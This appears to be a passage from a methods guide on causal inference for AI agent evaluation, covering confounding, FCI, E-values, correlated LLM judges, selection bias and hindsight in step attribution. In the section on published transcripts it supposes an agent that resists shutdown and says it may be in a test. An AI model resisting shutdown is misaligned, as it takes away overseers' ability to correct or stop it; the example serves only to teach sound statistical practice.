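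The quality of the policy can be a hidden cause when a log combines runs from several models or versions without labelling them. Among the agents Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, those that waited longer before their first edit fixed more bugs, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The six agents they examined more closely waited about as long on simple bugs as on complex ones. The delay is therefore largely a fixed trait of each agent. Better models may both wait longer and fix more bugs, so making a weak agent wait might not help it.

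User preferences can have a similar effect. A user who likes brief exchanges may write short instructions and rate quick answers highly, which would make short instructions look effective. Training exposure is harder to check because developers rarely publish their full training data. A model that saw a bug's fix during training may go straight to the right file and pass the tests, and an evaluator could mistake its directness for the reason it passed.

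Server load can also be a confounder. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) kept games played under heavy load separate from its main comparison of strategies, because overload can make model calls fail and trigger fallback moves. If one strategy had run mostly at busy times, it would have looked worse than it was.

### What a two-headed edge means

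The PC algorithm assumes that the log contains every common cause, but Fast Causal Inference (FCI) does not. FCI removes connections in the same way as PC, but its graph can show that a hidden common cause may exist. An arrowhead at a variable means that this variable does not cause the one at the other end. A circle means that the tests did not determine whether it does.

With only the first move and the outcome, FCI would draw a line with a circle at each end. It needs further columns to do better. Suppose the log also records whether the fridge was the object nearest the agent at the start, and how many steps the agent was allowed, and that the simulator chose both at random. The nearest object affects the first move, and the step limit affects only success. If starting at the fridge has no effect on success, FCI reasons as follows:

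1. The nearest object and success are each associated with the first move, but not with each other. The first move must be a collider, so the line from success has an arrowhead at the first move.
2. The first move and the step limit are each associated with success, but not with each other. Success must also be a collider, so the same line has an arrowhead at success.

The result is a two-headed edge, first move ↔ success. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that such an edge means neither variable causes the other and the two share a hidden cause. The edge doesn't identify that cause, and *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) notes that FCI cannot determine how many hidden causes a group of variables shares.

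If starting at the fridge did help, the nearest object would also predict success. If there were also a hidden common cause, FCI would leave a circle at the first-move end of the edge. *FRITL* (2021) interprets such an edge as a causal effect, a hidden common cause, or both.

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) points out that some patterns of independence rule out hidden common causes, and the fridge example contains one. If the nearest object predicts success overall but not among runs with the same first move, then the first move and success have no hidden common cause. Such a cause would make the first move a collider, and conditioning on the first move would link the nearest object to success. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* therefore goes too far when it states that FCI can never tell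 whether a cause and its effect also share a hidden cause.

FCI draws a two-headed edge partly because it finds no association between certain variables, so it can draw one by mistake if a small sample makes it miss a real association. Suppose the first move's effect on success accounts for their whole correlation of 0.37, and the nearest object has a correlation of 0.4 with the first move. The nearest object and success then have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.37, or about 0.15. With 81 runs, that is below the 0.22 needed for significance, so FCI would usually miss it and draw a two-headed edge between the first move and success, even though the first move causes success.

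*The Trap of Trajectory* attributes 7,064 of its 21,972 spurious pairs to hidden confounding. In one example, it reports a two-headed edge between exploring a house in a spiral and succeeding, and names policy quality as the hidden cause. The researchers chose that explanation themselves, since FCI can't identify what a hidden cause is. All the household runs they analysed were expert runs, so it is unclear how much policy quality varied. Their follow-up check is also hard to interpret, because it reports that spiral exploration still correlates with success when exploration is held fixed, and a feature that never varies can't be correlated with anything.

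### Adjusting for a proxy

A log that lacks the confounder may contain a proxy for it. For instance, an evaluator who doesn't know the task types could label each run by whether its instruction contains words such as "cool" or "chill". The table below shows the average gap between fridge-first runs and the others after adjusting for such a label. It assumes that the label is equally accurate for all runs, whatever the agent did and whether or not it succeeded.

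| Accuracy of the label | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|
| No label | 35 points |
| 80% | 28 points |
| 90% | 19 points |
| 95% | 12 points |
| 100% | 0 points |

A task-type label that is right 95% of the time still leaves about a third of the spurious gap, because each labelled group contains some runs of the other type. These few runs have a large effect because the first move depends so strongly on task type.

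An evaluator who knows how accurate the label is, for instance from checking a sample by hand, can correct for its errors with simple algebra. With 80% accuracy, an average of 58.4 of the 76 successful fridge-first runs would carry the "cooling" label. If c of the 76 were really cooling runs, then 0.8c + 0.2(76 − c) = 58.4, which gives c = 72, the true number. Repeating this for the other cells recovers the whole table. In a real sample the result would be noisier, and it would be wrong if the label were more accurate for some kinds of run than others.

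*The Trap of Trajectory* tests observed confounders by holding them fixed in edited or replayed runs. When the confounder is hidden, it instead holds fixed a proxy that the confounder causes. Conditioning on the proxy would remove part of the confounding, but setting it from outside removes none, because the intervention breaks the proxy's link to the hidden cause, which can still vary. In the fridge example, editing every instruction label to read "cooling" would not turn the heating tasks into cooling tasks.

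### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause cannot have had any effect. If an association appears anyway, something else must have produced it.

One agent's first move can't affect a separate run by another agent. Suppose a second agent attempts the same 200 tasks and solves 80% of the cooling tasks and 50% of the others. It will succeed on 77% of the tasks where the first agent started at the fridge and 55% of the rest. This gap shows that the tasks differ in some way that affects success, even if the log doesn't record how. Mehtiyev and Assunção's records would allow a check like this, because their agents attempted the same 500 bugs.

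Subtracting the control's gap does not reliably correct for the confounder. Here it would leave 14 points (35 minus 21), although the true effect of the first move is zero. The 14 points remain because the second agent is less sensitive to task type.

An evaluator could look for differences in policy quality by using a habit that can't affect the score as a negative control. If automatic tests check only an agent's code, the neatness of its closing message can't help it pass, so an association between neat messages and passing would suggest that better models do both. A negative control detects only the hidden causes it shares with the original comparison, so finding no association doesn't rule out the rest. For instance, an evaluator couldn't use a second agent's results to detect an accident early in the first agent's run.

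### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain an association. It usually starts from the risk ratio. Here, that is the success rate of fridge-first runs divided by that of other runs, 84.4% / 49.1% = 1.72.

The answer depends on two further ratios. Let a be how many times more common the hidden cause is among fridge-first runs than among the rest, and let b be how many times more likely it makes success among runs with the same first move. The largest risk ratio that the hidden cause can produce by itself is the bounding factor:

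B = a × b / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the size that a and b must both reach, if they are equal, for B to match the observed risk ratio RR. Setting a = b and solving gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the fridge-first runs, E = 1.72 + √(1.72 × 0.72), or about 2.8. A hidden cause that was 2.8 times as common among fridge-first runs and made success 2.8 times as likely could explain the whole association. One ratio can be smaller if the other is larger. If the hidden cause only doubled the chance of success, for example, it would have to be about 6.1 times as common among fridge-first runs. But neither ratio can be below 1.72, a condition known as Cornfield's inequality.

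The omitted task type is strong enough to explain why fridge-first runs succeed 1.72 times as often as the others. Cooling tasks make up 88.9% of fridge-first runs and 18.2% of other runs, so a is 4.9. The agent succeeds in 90% of cooling tasks and 40% of other tasks, so b is 2.25. The bounding factor is 4.9 × 2.25 / (4.9 + 2.25 − 1), or 1.79, which is above the observed ratio of 1.72.

The same formula can allow for sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is about 1.39 to 2.12, and the E-value for its lower end is 2.1. A hidden cause of that strength could lower the interval enough to include a risk ratio of 1, which means no effect.

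Medical researchers report E-values for observational studies, including the four case studies in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026). An E-value doesn't show whether a strong enough hidden cause exists, so evaluators have to compare it with causes they know about. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agents that checked their work had an advantage of 13% to 87%, which gives E-values from 1.5 to 3.1. Differences between agents can easily be that large. The best of Mehtiyev and Assunção's agents fixed 79.2% of the bugs and the worst 15.1%, a ratio of 5.2. If a log mixed two such agents without naming them, the better one would need to be only 1.2 times as common among runs with a check to explain a 13% advantage, and 2.4 times as common to explain an 87% advantage.

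### Judges with a shared bias

Hidden common causes can also bias several judges' scores in the same direction. Evaluators often ask several language models to judge the same answer, then average their scores or take a majority vote. Both methods work well if the judges' mistakes are unrelated, but the judges may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part and an independent part, each with a variance of 1. Averaging ten judges reduces the variance of the independent part to 0.1 but leaves the shared part at 1, so the total variance falls only from 2 to 1.1, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 1.

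Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the design-effect formula, nine such judges carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would probably have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

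Some items may be harder for every judge. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would reach about 94%. Sorting items by difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall with three levels and 13.5% with ten. Both figures probably understate the role of difficulty, because Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed, which is only a proxy for how hard an item is for a model.

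Stronger judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each was right on about 92% of 400 comparisons, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of about 0.2 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

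Treating votes on the same comparison as independent can change a conclusion. On repeated samples of 100 comparisons from one category, a test that counted every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each comparison once.

A panel of judges can be unreliable even when the correlation between their votes is low. Hossain and colleagues built test sets in which a group of judges with a strong preference for one answer position tended to be wrong together. As they raised the share of such cases from 5% to 20%, the accuracy of verdicts with at least 75% agreement fell from 90% to 79%. The measured correlation between votes also fell, to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent.

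### Separating quality from shared bias

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to remove shared bias by modelling it. They treat each judge's score as the result of the answer's true quality, one or more hidden confounders such as length, and noise. CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores, which shows which judges remain associated after conditioning on all the others. It splits this matrix into two parts:

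Θ = S − L

S holds direct links between particular judges and is mostly zeros. L holds the associations that come from the hidden factors. CARE can then estimate quality in two ways.

**CARE-SVD** is for numerical scores and assumes they follow a normal distribution. It treats the strongest pattern in L, its leading eigenvector, as quality, and gives the most weight to the judges that reflect it most.

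**CARE-Tensor** is for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. In its basic form, quality and a single confounder each have two values, giving four hidden states. The method sorts the judges into three groups, with no direct links between groups, and averages the products of three scores, one from each group. It then breaks these averages into four parts, one for each state, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an answer is good.

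Many different sets of hidden factors can produce the same associations between pairs of judges, so the method uses products of three scores. These can single out one set if the three groups are independent given quality and the confounder, all four states occur, and the states affect the scores in sufficiently different ways.

CARE-SVD uses only pairs, so it needs stronger assumptions. The hidden factors must be independent of one another and differ in strength, and their patterns of influence across the judges must be orthogonal, meaning that for any two factors, the products of their weights on each judge sum to zero. A panel in which the same judges respond positively to both quality and length breaks the last condition. Zhao and colleagues say that such violations are common in real data. They prove that small violations cause only small errors when the factors differ clearly in strength,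 and they add a correction that subtracts the weights of the other factors. In their simulations, the correction improved results when the patterns overlapped and slightly worsened them when they didn't.

#### Results

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 benchmarks, using between 11 and 20 small models as judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six benchmarks with numerical scores. The largest improvement over a majority vote was a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers. But a majority vote is a poor way to combine numerical ratings, and the reduction compared with a plain average was 9%.

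On the other six, one of the two versions of CARE was the most accurate method five times, but not always the same one. CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three of the six, including SHP, a set of human preferences between answers, where it scored 54% against 63%. An evaluator therefore has to choose the right version in advance. The paper describes CARE as working without correct answers, but its experiments used them to tune the method's settings on 15% of each dataset, set aside for that purpose.

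#### When quality is not the strongest factor

Neither version can identify which hidden factor is quality from the scores alone. CARE-SVD assumes that it is the strongest one, and on the six numerical benchmarks no other factor gave a lower error. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues took a panel that included two people and added a judge that scored answers by their length. Both people contributed to the first factor and hardly at all to the second, which the length judge dominated.

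They also simulated the opposite case, in which most judges' scores depended only on the confounder. As they strengthened the confounder, the accuracy of CARE-SVD, averaging and voting fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but they had given it the correct grouping of judges and a small labelled sample to identify quality. When quality may not be the strongest factor, they suggest using a few human ratings to identify it, or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly. The second option would fail if every judge had the same bias.

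Kohli argues that methods like CARE can't overcome the lack of independent information, but did not test CARE. The methods Kohli tested, apart from one with unstable results, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. CARE's results show that modelling the shared factors can help with small judges, but not whether it would help with the strongest models, whose errors Hossain and colleagues found to be much more alike. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking any panel against about 100 examples with trusted labels before choosing how to combine its votes.

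## Collider bias from filtered runs and from judging with hindsight

Two features of a run can be associated without sharing any cause if both affect whether the run is kept. Developers rarely keep every run. They discard failures, drop long transcripts to save money, or publish a few striking examples. Each of these rules conditions on something that happened during the run. Controlling for confounders doesn't remove the resulting bias, which is why *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* treats selection as a separate threat.

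### A filter that makes luck look harmful

Suppose a run is short if the agent has a lucky start (such as opening the right file first), a sound plan, or both. Each occurs in half of all runs, independently of the other. Out of 400 runs, 100 have both, 100 have only the lucky start, 100 have only the sound plan and 100 have neither. A developer keeps only the short runs.

| Kept runs | Sound plan | Unsound plan | Share with a sound plan |
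|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| No lucky start | 100 | 0 | 100% |

In the full set, half the plans are sound whether or not the run had a lucky start. But every kept run without a lucky start has a sound plan, because a run with neither would have been long and so filtered out. An analyst who saw only the 300 kept runs might wrongly conclude that early luck makes agents plan badly. The arithmetic is the same as for the two coins and the bell.

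Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) described how two diseases that are unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital patients, because either one can bring a person to hospital.

### The odds-ratio rule

The size of the bias depends only on how likely the filter is to keep each kind of run. The odds of a sound plan are the number of runs with one divided by the number without. The odds ratio divides the odds among runs with a lucky start by the odds among the rest, and equals 1 when the two features are unrelated. For two independent causes, the odds ratio among the kept runs is

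OR = (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁)

Here p₁₁ is the chance of keeping a run with both causes, p₀₀ with neither, p₁₀ with only the first and p₀₁ with only the second. In the example, this ratio is (1 × 0) / (1 × 1) = 0.

The rule follows from the table of counts. The odds ratio in the full set is (n₁₁ × n₀₀) / (n₁₀ × n₀₁). The filter multiplies each count by the chance that a run in that cell is kept, so it multiplies the odds ratio by the same ratio of those chances. If the causes are independent, the odds ratio in the full set is 1, and the filtered odds ratio depends only on the chances of being kept. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) gives a short proof.

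The factor can be above or below 1. The table below applies three other filters to the same 400 runs.

| Kept with neither cause | Kept with one | Kept with both | Odds ratio among kept runs | Sound plans after a lucky start | Sound plans otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 80% | 0.22 | 57% | 86% |
| 10% | 30% | 90% | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 20% | 80% | 2 | 80% | 67% |

In the first row, the causes substitute for each other. Once a run has one of them, the other adds little to its chance of being kept, so the two appear negatively correlated among kept runs. In the middle row, each cause triples the chance of being kept whether or not the other is present, so the filter creates no association between them. In the last row, the causes reinforce each other, so they appear positively correlated among kept runs.

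*Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) illustrates how observing an effect can create a negative or positive dependence between its causes. A man sneezes in a stranger's house, either from a cold or from an allergy to cats. If he then notices paw prints on the furniture, a cold becomes less likely. With smoke, the dependence between fuel and a spark is positive, because a fire needs both. Someone who sees smoke and learns that there was fuel has more reason to believe there was a spark.

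Two causes whose effects add up count as substitutes under this rule. If each raises the chance of being kept by 30 percentage points, from 10% with neither cause to 40% with one and 70% with both, the odds ratio is 0.44. Jiang and Ding prove more generally that if both causes push in the same direction and their joint effect is no more than the sum of their separate effects, the odds ratio among kept cases is never above the true one.

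Jiang and Ding point out that the association in Berkson's own examples was positive, although textbooks usually present Berkson's paradox as a negative association. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, adapt two of Berkson's cases to show that the association can be positive or negative. In one, diabetes multiplies a person's chance of being in the hospital sample by 1.4, gallbladder inflammation by 1.1, and the two together by 2.3. The joint multiplier is more than 1.4 × 1.1, and the odds ratio in the sample is 1.5. In the other case, the multipliers are 11, 6 and 20. The joint multiplier is less than 11 × 6, and the odds ratio is about 0.31.

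Looking only at the discarded runs is no safer. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when both causes affect selection in the same direction, the association is negative among the kept cases, the discarded cases or both. In the last row of the table above, the odds ratio is 2 among the kept runs and 0.28 among the discarded ones.

The four chances must be averaged over everything else that affects the filter. Suppose that on half the tasks the developer keeps 4% of runs regardless of luck or planning. On the other half, the developer keeps 4% of runs with neither cause, 20% with one and 100% with both. Luck and planning are not associated among the kept runs in either half, but when the halves are combined their odds ratio is 1.44. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel, 2013) amended the earlier condition for the sign of the association to cover such unobserved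 causes.

Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025) show in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* that the same interaction also determines the bias when the outcome is a count, such as the number of tool calls, or a continuous measurement, such as the time taken, rather than a yes-or-no result.

### Common filters on agent runs

**Successful runs only.** Suppose an agent checks its work in half of its runs, equally often on easy and hard tasks. It succeeds in 95% of easy runs with a check and 90% without, and in 60% of hard runs with a check and 30% without. Among successful runs, 39% of those with a check were on hard tasks, compared with 25% of those without. This difference arises because hard runs are less likely to succeed without a check, so the filter removes more of them. An analyst who studied only the successes could wrongly conclude that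 difficulty prompts the agent to check.

**Failed runs only.** Research on failure attribution, which tries to locate the step that made a run fail, usually starts from failures. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) tests its method on 184 failed runs, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also scores methods only on failed runs. This is reasonable if the aim is to find an error that is known to exist, but the data can't show how often successful runs contain the same error. Also, if either of two faults is enough to make a run fail, a failed run without one fault is more likely to have the other, even if the faults occur independently across all runs.

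Medicine has a similar problem with autopsy records. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes an autopsy-based claim that arteriosclerosis and cancer were negatively correlated. Its author and the physician Willem van der Linden showed that differences in death rates could produce this pattern even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

**Short runs only.** A step limit can act as a filter if the evaluator drops unfinished runs. Suppose a fast agent and a careful agent each attempt 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The fast agent finishes 100 easy runs and 80 hard ones, while the careful agent finishes 90 and 30. Both succeed in 90% of the easy runs they finish and 50% of the hard ones. Among finished runs, the careful agent succeeds in 80% and the fast one in 72%, because hard tasks make up a smaller share of the careful agent's finished runs. If unfinished runs count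 as failures, the careful agent succeeds in 48% of its runs and the fast one in 65%. An agent's memory can apply a similar filter if it is more likely to store short runs.

Suppose a search tool scores each page for relevance and popularity, adds the two scores, and returns the top 10% of pages. If the two scores are independent and follow the same normal distribution, their correlation among the returned pages is −0.71. Returning the top half instead would give −0.47. An agent that reads only the returned pages would find that the more popular ones tend to be less relevant, although popularity and relevance are unrelated across all pages. The same thing happens when a developer selects the best runs by a combined score for quality and speed.

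**Published transcripts.** Suppose an agent resists shutdown in 5% of runs and says it may be in a test in 20%, and the two are independent. Researchers publish half of the runs with both features, 5% of those with only resistance, 2% of those with only the mention of a test, and 1% of the rest. In the published transcripts, the agent resists in 57% of the runs that mention a test and 21% of the others. A reader could easily infer that suspicion of a test leads to resistance. If the researchers instead published half of all runs with either feature, and still 1% of the rest, the figures would be 5% and 72%, and suspicion would seem to prevent resistance. The reader needs to know how the researchers chose the transcripts before drawing either conclusion.

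### Restoring the excluded runs

The direct check is to put the excluded runs back and measure the association again. In the first example, adding back the 100 long runs brings the share of sound plans to 50% in both rows.

Sorting the kept runs into more groups usually does not help and can make the bias worse. Suppose the developer keeps 80% of short runs and 20% of long ones. Among the kept runs, plans are sound in 50% of those with a lucky start and 80% of those without, a gap of 30 points. An analyst who tries to correct this by comparing runs of the same length will find a gap of 50 points among the short runs, because the comparison conditions fully on length, while the filter did so only partly.

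Sorting can help when the record contains another variable on the path that the filter opened. For example, sorting the fast and careful agents' finished runs by difficulty removes the careful agent's apparent advantage, because both succeed equally often on finished tasks of the same difficulty. This comparison still leaves out the unfinished runs, which an evaluator comparing the agents would need to count.

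An evaluator who can't store every run can choose a filter that introduces less bias. Jiang and Ding note that the odds ratio stays correct if the chance of keeping a run depends only on the outcome or only on the suspected cause. Suppose an agent has a certain habit in 500 of 1,000 runs and fails in 50 of those, compared with 100 of the other 500. The odds ratio for failure is 0.44. Keeping every failure and a random tenth of the successes leaves 50 failures and 45 successes with the habit, and 100 failures and 40 successes without it. The odds ratio is still 0.44, but the failure rates now appear to be 53% and 71% instead of 10% and 20%. The odds ratio would also be wrong if the evaluator kept mostly short successes and the habit made runs longer.

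If the developer knows the chance of keeping each kind of run, they can undo the filter by weighting each kept run by 1 divided by its chance of being kept. In the store that keeps 80% of short runs and 20% of long ones, a short run counts as 1.25 runs and a long one as 5, which restores the original 100 runs of each kind. Weighting can't repair the first example, where the developer kept no long runs.

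When the chances of selection are unknown, the analyst has to estimate them, and a simple model may leave out the interaction between the causes of selection. Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that researchers often leave it out when estimating the weights. Since the interaction determines the bias, such weights don't adequately correct it.

Even without the excluded cases, we can bound the true association if we know roughly how the filter worked. Jiang and Ding use a study of sudden infant death that reported an odds ratio of 1.42 for mothers' use of antibiotics during pregnancy. If antibiotic use and the death each made a family more likely to be in the study, and neither strengthened the other's effect, the filter can only have lowered the odds ratio, so the true value would be at least 1.42. Similarly, if two habits of an agent are still positively associated after a filter that should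 lower their association, the association in the full set is at least as strong.

### Judges who know how the run ended

Evaluators often give a judge the whole transcript and the final result, then ask which step was at fault. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, argue that this conditions on the effects of the step the judge is scoring. They define a step's effect as the expected change in outcome if the agent had taken another action there and everything earlier had stayed the same:

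E[Y | history, do(A_t = a′)] − E[Y | history, do(A_t = a)]

Here A_t is the action at step t, and the history contains only what came before it. If the log contains everything the agent saw, then among runs with the same history, the action varies only because of the model's random sampling. Task difficulty then can't confound the comparison, because it affects the action only through the history. This argument fails if the comparison also holds later actions or the outcome fixed, because the action helped cause them.

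From this, He and colleagues predicted that a judge shown the whole run will blame later steps than one shown only part of it. They estimated the effects of steps by replaying runs, but the estimates were too noisy to show which step had mattered. They therefore tested the judge by changing what it could see, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

#### The experiment

The runs came from a task called file localization, in which a coding agent reads a report of a software problem and names the files that need changing. He and colleagues used 70 runs from ten software projects. GPT-5.5 drove the agent and also served as the main judge. It judged each run twice, using the same scoring instructions:

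- In the full condition, it saw every step and the outcome.
- In the partial condition, it saw the first 60% of the steps and not the outcome.

The researchers measured the position of the chosen step in each run, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The average position was 0.214 in the partial condition and 0.751 in the full condition, a shift of 0.537 (95% confidence interval 0.459 to 0.610). The judge chose a later step in the full condition in 59 of the 70 runs, the same step in ten and an earlier one in one.

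Two other judges, Qwen3.6-plus and the code-specialised Qwen3-coder-plus, repeated the test on 23 of the runs. Their choices moved later by 0.435 and 0.394, compared with 0.534 for GPT-5.5 on the same runs. The judges did not differ significantly, but with only 23 runs the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In the full condition of the study by He and colleagues, the main judge in 90% of runs picked a step that opened or revealed a file needing changes, although only 41% of all steps did so. Among such steps it favoured later ones, with an average position of 0.746 where an even choice would give 0.5. But it did more than pick the last such step, since always choosing that step would have matched the judge's exact choice in only 24% of runs, compared with about 5% for a random step.

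#### How much of the shift comes from hindsight

The partial condition prevented the judge from choosing any step in the last 40% of the run. A judge that picked steps at random would therefore choose an average position of 0.5 in the full condition and 0.3 in the partial one, a shift of 0.2. He and colleagues had predicted a shift between 0.15 and 0.30 before the experiment, so a random judge would have confirmed their prediction.

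They had noticed a similar flaw in an earlier design, which cut the run off just before the step their replay estimate had selected. Fixing the cut at 60% made it independent of that estimate but still limited which steps the judge could choose.

The limit probably does not explain the whole shift. In the partial condition, the judge chose a step about 36% of the way through what it could see (0.214 divided by 0.6). If it had chosen a step equally far through the full run, the shift would have been only 0.14. A cleaner test would show the judge the full run but let it choose only from the first 60%, so that any remaining shift would come from the extra information.

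The experiment also changed two things at once, because the full condition added both the later steps and the outcome. The partial condition still involved hindsight, since a judge that blames a step a fifth of the way through the run has seen many of the steps that followed it. The experiment therefore compares more hindsight with less, whereas He and colleagues define a step's effect without any hindsight.

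Only 19 of the 70 runs failed. In a successful run there may be no step to blame, and the most important step may be the one that found the right file. That could help explain why the judge so often picked steps that revealed the right files, and why it picked later steps once it had access to them. Testing only failed runs would be closer to how developers use such judges.

### Collider bias, post-treatment bias or hindsight

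He and colleagues call the shift collider bias. A later action can be a collider, because it depends both on the step in question and on other events, such as what a search tool returned. If those other events also affect the outcome, comparing only runs with the same later action would distort the step's apparent effect. However, the odds-ratio rule shows that this distortion can go in either direction, so a collider by itself doesn't imply that blame should move later.

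Later actions are often also intermediate steps between an earlier mistake and the outcome, so comparing only runs that share a later action tends to understate the earlier mistake's effect. Suppose an agent misreads a report at step 3, edits the wrong file at step 12 as a result, and fails. Among runs with the same edit at step 12, it makes no difference whether the agent misread the report, so step 3 looks harmless and an evaluator blames step 12.

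He and colleagues also use the term "post-treatment bias", which fits their argument better because it covers both errors. The treatment is the action the analyst is studying, and the bias comes from conditioning on something the action affected. The same argument applies to process reward models, which developers train to score the individual steps of a run, because their training labels often come from completed runs and so can include information from later steps. He and colleagues did not test any such model.

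Both terms describe errors in comparing many runs, but a judge reads one run at a time. It may rate an action as less sensible after seeing that the run failed, as people often do. Information that reveals nothing about the run can also sway a judge. In a test reported in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with access to the working environment both confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database. One had also received a false warning from an earlier screening, and gave the run 0.70 instead of 0.99. The warning was neither a collider nor an effect of the agent's work, yet it changed the score. "Hindsight" is therefore the safer term for what He and colleagues measured, since their experiment doesn't show how the judge used the later steps.

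### When later evidence helps

Later steps can also contain evidence that a judge needs. If an agent says at step 4 that a function is in a certain file, the output at step 9 may show that it isn't. A judge who stopped reading at step 4 could say whether the claim was reasonable, but not whether it was correct.

Some definitions of an error depend on what happens afterwards. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. This excludes mistakes that the agent later repaired, so a judge must see the later steps to apply the definition. A judge that picks a later step for this task is therefore not necessarily biased.

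The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) compared ways of finding the responsible agent and the decisive step in failed runs by teams of agents. Judges that read the whole log at once were the best at naming the agent but the worst at naming the step, where their average accuracy was below random guessing. Judges that read the log step by step were the best at naming the step. The paper attributes the whole-log judges' low accuracy on the step to the difficulty of finding one step in a long history, so the result does not show that knowing the ending misled them. Giving the judges the ground truth improved every method's accuracy on both the agent and the step.

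*CoLFA* (2026) tries to use later evidence without holding an agent responsible for what it couldn't have known. Its judge receives the outcome and uses later corrections to decide whether an error was decisive, but is instructed to assess each action by the task and the information available at that step. This instruction may not work, since the judge has already seen how the run ended. An evaluator could instead have the judge score each step before seeing the next one, then score them all again after the full run. Comparing the two sets of scores would show which ones changed with hindsight, and a person could check whether the later steps justified the change.

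## Interventional tests that change the environment or the instructions

An evaluator who controls a test can set the suspected cause directly instead of waiting for it to vary. If a coin flip decides whether a run starts at the fridge, the first move can't depend on the task, the agent's plan, or any cause that nobody recorded or thought of. Any difference in success must then come from the first move or from chance.

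### What random assignment removes

Suppose the evaluator of the household agent repeats the 200 runs, again with 100 cooling tasks and 100 others, but flips a coin before each run to decide whether the agent must go to the fridge first. On average, each group of runs has 50 cooling tasks and 50 others, so each has 45 + 20 = 65 successes out of 100. The 35-point gap disappears, even though the evaluator has no record of task type and doesn't know that it matters.

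A single experiment will not balance the groups so evenly. One group might get 56 of the cooling tasks and the other 44. With 100 runs in each group, chance alone produces a gap of up to about 13 points in 95% of such experiments. More runs reduce this error, but the evaluator would need about 350 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points. Running every task twice, once with each first move, also reduces it because both groups then contain the same tasks. With 100 tasks, half of them cooling tasks, this would narrow the 13 points to about 11.

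Randomisation protects the comparison only if the evaluator keeps every run in its assigned group. Suppose the agent always follows the instruction to start at the fridge in cooling tasks but ignores it in half of the other tasks. Dropping the runs where it ignored the instruction would leave 50 cooling runs and 25 runs of other tasks in the fridge group, which would then succeed 73% of the time against 65% for the other group. Dropping those runs would create this gap even though the first move has no effect on success.

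### The grass-sand experiment

The T-maze experiment by Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind is an early model for testing AI agents in this way. In its causal graph, an unrecorded cause C determines both the type of floor and the side on which the pill lies. The agent's turn may depend on the pill, on the floor or on both. For agent A, which trained only in mazes where floor and pill matched, two paths therefore connect the pill to the turn:

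- pill → turn
- pill ← C → floor → turn

The two paths can't be separated using records of matched mazes, even by adjusting for the floor. Adjustment requires mazes with the same floor but different pill positions, and the matched set contains none.

The researchers therefore changed the mazes themselves, working as outside analysts without information about the agents' training. For each maze, they chose one of the two matched layouts at random, decided at random whether to switch the pill to the other side, and let the agent finish. In separate tests, they randomised the floor instead. They estimated each probability from 1,000 simulated runs (rollouts).

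| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left when the pill is on the left, matched mazes | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Turns right when the pill is on the right, matched mazes | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Turns left when researchers put the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Turns right when researchers put the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Turns left when researchers set the floor to grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
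| Turns right when researchers set the floor to sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill. Agent B's figures in the last two rows are about 0.5 because the pill was on the left about half the time, regardless of the floor, so they don't indicate poor performance.

Agent B may never have made a wrong turn. The researchers started each estimate from a flat prior, which treats every probability as equally likely before any data. With that prior, 248 correct turns out of 248 give an estimate of 249/250, or 0.996. A sample of 248 is plausible because 1,000 rollouts provide about 250 for each of the four combinations of floor and pill.

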